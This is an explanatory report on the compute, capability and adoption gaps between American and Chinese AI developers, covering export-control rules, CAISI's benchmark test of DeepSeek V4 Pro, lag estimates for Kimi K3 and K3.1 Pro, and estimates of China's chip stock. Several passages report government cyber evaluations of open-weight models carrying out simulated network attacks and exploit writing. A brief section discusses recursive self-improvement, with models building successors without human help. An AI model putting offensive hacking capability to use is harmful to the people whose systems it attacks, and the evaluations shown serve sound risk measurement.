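# Compute and capability gaps between Chinese and Western AI developers, and how they shape governance positions

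## The developers, the chips and the question

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The American companies have access to several times as much computing power, or compute, as their Chinese rivals, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Officials and executives in both countries cite these gaps when they argue over chip sales, safety rules and possible agreements to limit AI. It is less clear how much the gaps shape their positions.

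### The developers

Three American companies lead AI development: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Europe has its own developers, such as Mistral in Paris, but none of them leads. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls China the only country besides the US with well-resourced labs pursuing the frontier, meaning the highest level of capability to date.

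The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai are specialist AI companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes the chatbot Doubao. In April, Fortune (2026) described Doubao as China's most-used AI app, with 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday. Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and Xiaomi also train models.

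Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed and sell access through their own servers or a partner's. Open weights spread quickly, no one can recall them, and users can remove the developer's safeguards. The Chinese company ByteDance, however, has kept most of its models closed. Stanford HAI, a university institute, found that Baidu was moving from closed models to open ones, while Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese labs seemed to be starting to keep their best models to themselves.

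### Why models need so much compute

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, the developer's chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next piece, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

Engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate how much compute inference and training need. Running one token (a word or part of a word) through a model takes about two operations per parameter. Training on a token takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations as the prediction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. Inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed 60 trillion tokens for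 its users, which a popular model does before long. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model.

Demand for compute has risen further because developers now let models work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more compute per question. This practice has become widespread, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Research has also increased demand, because developers find better training methods by running experiments, which require compute. Anthropic argues from this that better algorithms cannot replace chips for long, since a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more of those algorithms.

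That argument gets stronger if AI does the research. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, with less and less human work. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, treats it as a spectrum. At one end, labs use AI to write code and tune chips, as they have for years. At the other, models would build their successors with no human help, which Rhodium Group considers not yet possible but perhaps near. Anthropic and many advocates of tight chip controls expect recursive self-improvement to give the frontrunner a decisive lead, so they think the present compute advantage should be used quickly. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, has played down recursive self-improvement as one more step in normal development. Huang thinks tighter controls would only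 speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

### From chip design to the power station

Producing AI chips starts with design. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the leading AI chips for sale, and Google and Amazon design their own. American firms also dominate chip-design software. China's strongest designer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend series.

China is weaker in chip manufacturing than in chip design. The most advanced contract manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung of South Korea also near the front. China's main equivalent, SMIC, works with older equipment. The reason is lithography, the use of light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which draws the finest features. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Dutch ban on exporting these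 machines should in principle keep China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre generations. Chinese factories can still use older deep-ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it running. South Korean firms and the American company Micron make it. China cannot yet make it at scale, which some experts see as a main limit on Huawei's output, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). ChangXin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to catch up, and could still buy American chipmaking equipment in September 2025.

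The finished chips go into data centres. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank. Higher spending by American companies explains part of this lead. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft alone spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

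China has the advantage in electricity. Its power is abundant and cheap, as Anthropic concedes, while American builders face limited grid capacity, slow permits and growing local opposition. Cheap power lets a country run less efficient chips at a tolerable cost, but the country still has to obtain the chips.

China also holds a strong position in raw materials. It restricts exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which advanced manufacturers need. In July 2025 the US dropped a new licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms.

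The US leads in chip design but has no monopoly to enforce, because allies and partners hold much of the rest of the supply chain. German firms, for instance, supply the optics and lasers inside ASML's machines, and Japanese firms supply chemicals and factory tools. CSIS (2025) concluded that the success of American policy would depend on the ability of allied and partner governments to apply their own controls.

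### How an export control works

The US treats AI chips as "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A 2018 law gives the president authority to control their export, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes the procedure.

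Each item on the Commerce Control List has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. For AI chips, the description depends largely on total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination applies for a licence. The Commerce Department has nine days to decide or to pass the application on. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it and have 30 days to object, and a department that is overruled can appeal through a series of committees as far as the president. Violators can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

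A chip that requires an export licence can still be sold abroad if the government grants one. Almost nothing ships under a "presumption of denial", while under case-by-case review the outcome depends on what the administration in office wants. The same chip can therefore be off the market in spring and on sale by autumn without any change to the control list.

Other rules depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) give a presumption of denial as the most common policy for licence applications. A well-known weakness is that the list does not automatically cover legally separate subsidiaries and sister companies. Huawei, which is on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese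 government consortium in 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to dealing with American suppliers. In 2025 BIS wrote a rule to cover affiliates of listed firms, then suspended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027.

US law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip falls under US jurisdiction if two conditions are met. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, the seller must know that it is going to a restricted country or, for advanced computing chips, to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate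 parent is in China. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a processor from Taiwan usually meets the first condition.

These rules apply to physical goods, so for years a Chinese developer could rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in a third country without anyone exporting anything to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this in November 2026.

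### Compute, capability and adoption

People who say that China is "behind" or "catching up" may be talking about any of three gaps. The compute gap is the ratio between the computing power that each side's developers can use. The capability gap is the difference in what their best models can do, measured either in scores or in the months a Chinese model takes to match an American one. The adoption gap is the difference in how many people and businesses rely on each side's models, and for how much of their work.

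The compute gap and the capability gap can change independently. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written to accompany a near-future scenario, asks why a fivefold American lead in compute would leave China only three to six months behind, and answers that individual projects, rather than countries, train models. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China put two-thirds of its own 15 percent into one project, that project would have at least as much compute as OpenAI, while the ratio between the two countries' compute would stay the same. Chinese developers can also narrow the capability gap without narrowing the compute gap by training on the outputs of American models (distillation).

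Adoption can even favor Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among many developers' models, were all Chinese, and that price was a large part of their appeal. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic replies that large businesses still prefer closed frontier models. Both can be true, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who care about price and switch models easily.

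A lead in capability may also matter less to one side than to the other. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan argued that China is running several races at once and puts more weight on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. Chan attributes this partly to government priorities and partly to the shortage of compute and capital.

### Does the gap change what a government wants?

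International cooperation on AI safety can mean experts sharing findings, common testing methods, a ceiling on the size of training runs, or inspectors in data centres. Does being ahead or behind in AI change which of these a government will accept? It might not, because a government can oppose limits for ideological or commercial reasons and cite the AI race afterwards. Officials also act on the gap they believe exists, which may differ from the one analysts measure. A position that shifted when the gap did would be good evidence of an effect. The question has at least four possible answers.

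One possibility is that the leader avoids limits. A rule that binds everyone slows the leader most, and if the prize is large enough, no delay is worth it. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, described such a prize at a congressional hearing. He predicted that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win the 21st century as well as the AI race.

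Others hold that the leader can accept limits and stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, starts from a tenfold compute advantage and estimates that concrete safety demands would reduce it by 1 or 2 percent, to 9.8 times at the lowest. That reasoning works for testing and reporting rules but not for a long pause by one side, because a leader that is six months ahead and stops for a year can end up behind however many chips it owns. This is why some advocates want to widen the lead first. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* include extending it to allow more time for managing risks and to gain leverage. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months and warns that governments would hesitate to regulate in a neck-and-neck race. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that its proposals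 would hold back, but if its warning is right, a leader should become more willing to accept limits as its lead grows.

The follower may seek limits on the leader, since a pause holds the leader back most and gives everyone else time. The campaign group Pause AI, quoted on Alexander's blog, expects China to want an international pause if a treaty guarantees that other nations will stop too.

The follower may also refuse limits that would fix its place. Suppose the leader has 70 units of compute and the follower has 10. A freeze at current holdings would make the seven-to-one ratio permanent, while a common ceiling of 70 would stop only the leader and let the follower catch up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 resembles the freeze because it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India has always refused to sign it, calling it discriminatory.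 A government that supports a ceiling but rejects a freeze is probably protecting its chance to catch up. One that would accept either has some other motive, plausibly fear of the technology.

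## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro: how many months behind

On May 1, 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released a week earlier. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, so its estimate is the closest thing to an official US figure.

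### The nine benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. CAISI compared V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks in five domains. The American models were GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model; Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February; and GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model used mainly to compare prices. The table gives the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and the two stronger American models solved.

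| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
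| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, and nearly tied it on GPQA-Diamond. V4 Pro fell far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges), PortBench (rewriting software tools in another programming language) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). DeepSeek's technical report includes none of those three benchmarks.

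PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held out, so developers cannot just download the tasks. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its tasks semi-private, so a few third parties may have seen them. Public benchmarks are more prone to contamination, in which the questions or close copies end up in a model's training data and raise its score above what it would get on fresh tasks.

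CAISI had seen the same pattern in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on the SMT mathematics contest, 93.1 percent to 91.8, but solved only 40 percent of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, against 73.5 percent for GPT-5. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, CAISI found them behind on price as well as performance. But V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model nearest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs.

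### From test scores to months

To estimate a lag from the nine percentages, CAISI first reduced each model's results to one number. It used item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of students' answers. In CAISI's version, every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The probability is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, rises towards 100 percent for easier tasks and falls towards zero for harder ones.

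CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best matched the observed successes and failures. Because the estimates account for difficulty, CAISI can compare models that took different tests. A model that solves half of a hard set gets a higher ability estimate than one that solves half of an easy set. CAISI's comparison over time used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

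Under this formula, a model's odds of solving a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). When two models face the same task, the difficulty δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities θ. CAISI set the scale so that a 200-point lead triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, with margins of error between 27 and 46 points.

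GPT-5.5 is therefore 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which makes its odds of solving a task about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and V4 Pro's are 0.08, a success rate of about 7 percent. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99 percent of the time, V4 Pro still solves it 89 percent of the time, so the difference matters most on tasks that the stronger model can only just do.

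No benchmark in the table shows a gap as wide as 50 against 7, because each one mixes tasks of many difficulties. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, reduce the difference between their overall scores.

The last step is to convert ability into a lag in months. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI also fitted a straight line through each country's leading models and found the American line roughly eight months ahead. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

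The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the AI research group Epoch AI, pools many benchmarks using a related method and gives almost the same result for V4 Pro. V4 Pro scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scores higher than both, at 151.0. The first American model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6. The eight-month estimate may therefore fit DeepSeek better than China as a whole, although the two Chinese models' margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain.

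### Objections to CAISI's method

The measured lag depends heavily on how CAISI designed its test suite. CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results, which rules out choosing them after the fact because V4 Pro did badly on them. It gave each of the five domains equal weight, so cyber's one benchmark, a hacking test, counts as much as the three in mathematics combined. Of the nine benchmarks, the three on which V4 Pro did worst carry half the total weight. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks. A suite with more mathematics and less hacking would have produced a shorter lag.

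CAISI's test conditions may also have lowered V4 Pro's scores. It ran the longer tasks with a simple, generic agent program and a fixed token budget, whereas a developer would tune the program to the model. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It responds that every model had the same program and budget, and that it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to rule out a faulty set-up. Reproducing that result is a good check on the set-up for question-and-answer tests, but a weaker one for long tasks with tools.

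The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts depending on the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the cost of a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. At those prices, $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with V4 Pro.

CAISI's statistical model also reduces each AI model's ability to a single number, θ. It assumes that a task that is hard for one AI model is hard for all of them, yet V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and clearly lost to it in hacking. A single θ per model cannot reproduce both results. CAISI says it chose this version of item response theory because it is simple and predicts well. Epoch AI's version adds a slope for each benchmark, which measures how sharply scores respond to ability, but it also gives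 each model a single number.

Outsiders cannot check PortBench, since publishing the tasks would spoil them. CAISI has promised to describe the benchmark in detail and give a fuller account of its own method. Both publishers have a stake in the results, since DeepSeek wants customers and CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls. The ranking still looks solid, because 199 points separate V4 Pro from Opus 4.6 and the margins of error are under 30, but the conversion into months is less reliable.

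### Kimi K3: one model, many lags

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time was American.

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by Arena, an AI evaluator. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* described the American lead as "all but erased".

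Broader tests gave a different result. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared K3's lag on Epoch's index with its lag on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics.

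| Measure | Kimi K3's lag at release |
|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | None: K3 was ahead |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

All five results are for the same model and differ mainly in what they test. As scaling01 points out, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, so it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. The 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published lean even further toward everyday usefulness. Twenty-four test vision or agent tasks, and none covers hacking, biology, chemistry or long documents. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12.

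K3 looked weakest at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's announcement, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 and the previous best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, reached 11. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most reliable American models.

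In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The institutes did not convert the difference into months. They called their results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based on that one benchmark. The simulated network also had no defenders.

Other cyber tests do measure the lag in months. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on short hacking tasks, but on the long simulated attack it matched only a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, compared with eight months overall in CAISI's evaluation. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly,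 because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap had widened again.

### The newest readings

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on October 23, 2026, and released its weights on November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53.

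In the most recent comparison, by Raschka, the Chinese model K3.1 Pro had 337 points on the Progress Index on December 3, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, so K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost six months behind.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. Cyber comparisons have become harder to interpret. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing it, so a low hacking score no longer shows what the developer is capable of.

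Newspapers often quote percentages instead of months, which makes the gap look tiny. Stanford HAI put the American lead on a leaderboard at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent, "the lowest on record".

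A percentage gap between two scores means little unless the reader knows the scale. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was 3 percent below Fable 5, which corresponds to a lag of more than four months. GPT-4, from March 2023, is only 22 percent below Fable 5 on the same index, despite three years of rapid progress between them. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score on CAISI's scale would cut the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro from 37 percent to 20 percent without changing the models' abilities.

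### How the calculation changes the lag

Analysts can calculate very different lags from the same index and scores. Companies release models at intervals, and a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. DeepSeek-R1, released on January 20, 2025, scores 139.7 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o1, which scores 142.7, came out 34 days before R1, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which scores 136.6, came out 130 days before it. R1's lag is therefore about one month when measured from the nearest model above it and about four months when measured from the nearest below.

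Raschka counts from the first American model that matched or exceeded the score, which gives the shorter lag. scaling01 reports both ends of the range, but prefers to fit a smooth trend through each country's leading models and measure the gap between them. For K3 on Epoch's index, that gap is 6.1 months, above its range of 4.4 to 5.3 months. A trend line discounts a single strong release, which is sensible if K3 was a lucky outlier but wrong if Moonshot had started to improve faster.

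The lag also depends on the day it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind 29 days later, though neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. The lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Measured on the day paying users could first use K3.1 Pro, it was 52 days. A lag averaged over a long period, like Epoch's figure of seven months, is less sensitive to such choices than a figure for one release.

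Old benchmarks also distort the comparison, because once every good model scores near the maximum, they can no longer show which is ahead. Three of CAISI's nine benchmarks were close to that point. The chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis compared models on the benchmarks of their own era and found that DeepSeek V3 had practically caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5. But OpenAI had by then released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and scored more than nine points higher than V3 on Epoch's index.

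Contamination is harder to establish. V4 Pro did poorly on both of CAISI's held-out benchmarks, which is consistent with the suspicion that public tests overstate its ability. But it also did poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on a university's hacking platform and does not count as held out. A developer can also raise a model's public scores by training it on similar tasks, without using the benchmark questions. CAISI's scores are not enough to distinguish this from contamination, and in either case a customer whose tasks were unfamiliar to the model would be disappointed.

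All of these lags are measured between released models. Anthropic's staff could use a model called Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, but the company did not launch it until April 7. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, followed on June 9. Counting from Fable 5's release therefore leaves out three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the true gap between laboratories could be larger or smaller than the public one. It is probably larger if American companies hold back their strongest models for longer.

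A government planning ahead needs a forecast of when the follower will reach today's best model. In July, scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level on December 23, 2026, eight and a half months after that model's launch. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index when its weights came out in early November, about seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. The forecast used Epoch's index instead, so the comparison is imperfect, but the forecast was probably a little too pessimistic about Moonshot.

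### When the same lag means a bigger gap

A lag in months says nothing about how much better the leading model is. That depends on how quickly the frontier is moving:

gap in points = points gained per year × lag in years

Epoch AI calculates that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points (14 × 7/12). Models without long reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, so the same lag equaled 3.5 points. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, a seven-month lag would equal about 16 points. A Chinese developer could therefore stay seven months behind and still fall further behind in capability as progress speeds up.

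Converting points to months at 14 points a year works well for Kimi K3. The model was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, or 4.4 months, which is at the lower end of scaling01's range. The conversion works less well over short periods. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind since January. At the usual pace, four months would equal fewer than 5 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that the frontier was moving unusually fast. It rose by 11.4 points between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 21 points a year. Measuring the lag from the American model with the next higher score would also make it look short.

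Which measure matters depends on what a government is worried about. AISI uses months because it treats the lag as the time defenders have to fix their systems before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as today's best closed ones. Someone who expects a lead in AI to decide an economic or military contest should care more about points. If the lag shrank from seven months to five while the pace of progress doubled, defenders would have less time, yet the American lead would grow from 8 points to almost 12, so officials could truthfully say either that China was catching up or that it was falling behind.

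## Counting the chips each side can use

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so analysts infer each country's compute from company filings, production estimates, news of smuggling cases and satellite images. In most recent estimates, American companies have six to nine times as much compute as Chinese companies.

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count means little. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers divided by those of Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, a weakened chip designed for China, but they amount to only 224,000 H100e. The unit works well for training, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed. It understates the H20's usefulness for inference, where memory speed matters more and the H20 may outperform the H100.

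### The four sources of Chinese compute

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up four sources of compute. It leaves out the H200 chips that Nvidia hoped to sell under new licences, because the orders were still unconfirmed.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
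| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About two-thirds of the total comes from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's. The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Huawei supplies just over three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller designers supply the rest.

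ChinaTalk estimated smuggled and rented chips with Monte Carlo simulations, which pick a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, add up the values, and repeat this many thousands of times. One piece of news can change the results a lot. ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after reports of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The biggest unknown among rented chips is the ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

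ChinaTalk's range for the total is probably too wide. Its lower end is roughly the sum of the four low figures and its upper end the sum of the four high ones, so the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is more like 2.2 to 4 million.

In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated the compute needed to train Chinese models and serve their users, which came to at least 558,000 H100e. He then assumed that the whole fleet runs at 20 percent utilisation, which also gives 2.8 million. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence because it depends on this assumption. Utilisation of 40 percent would have given 1.4 million.

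Another rough check comes from a Chinese government speech, cited by a ChinaTalk reader, that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second, about what an H100 performs on 16-bit numbers. If the speech used 16-bit precision, China had about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside the country.

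Smuggling may be larger than ChinaTalk estimated. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server and cooling, so the total would be at least a million H100e, and more if many of the chips are newer. Their estimate covers most of an additional year, which explains part of the difference from ChinaTalk's.

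Some people doubt that rented chips should count in full. ChinaTalk suggests that overseas data centres are too far away for large training runs. A reader objected that distance hardly matters for training, which seems right, because the chips that must exchange data quickly all sit in the same building. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

### From a total to a ratio

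ChinaTalk compares its total with Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers have sold 20 million H100e worldwide. If American companies could use everything that Chinese companies cannot, they would have 17.2 million H100e to China's 2.8 million, a ratio of about 6 to 1. The low and high ends of ChinaTalk's range give ratios of 10 to 1 and 3 to 1. This somewhat overstates the American total because some of the remaining chips belong to companies in other countries.

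Counting by location gives a similar answer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 percent to China, or roughly 7 to 1. That method counts a chip in Malaysia for neither country, even if ByteDance rents it. Dan Wang also puts the gap at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack (2026) uses 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

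Anthropic cites a higher figure, 11:1, but this is a forecast of the gap if the US tightens its restrictions. ChinaTalk's numbers make it plausible. If China lost its million rented H100e and American companies gained them, the gap would rise from 6:1 to 10:1. The US rule of November 2026 is meant to cut off China's access to those chips.

### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group projected the compute gap under two American policies. It compared the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

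In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the big US cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7x in 2027 and then narrows. In the strict scenario, the US enforces its controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales, which doubles the gap in 2027 from 6x to 12x. By 2030 the gap also depends on how much China's own chip industry has grown.

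| Gap in 2030 | Weak growth in Chinese chip output | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 17x | 5x |

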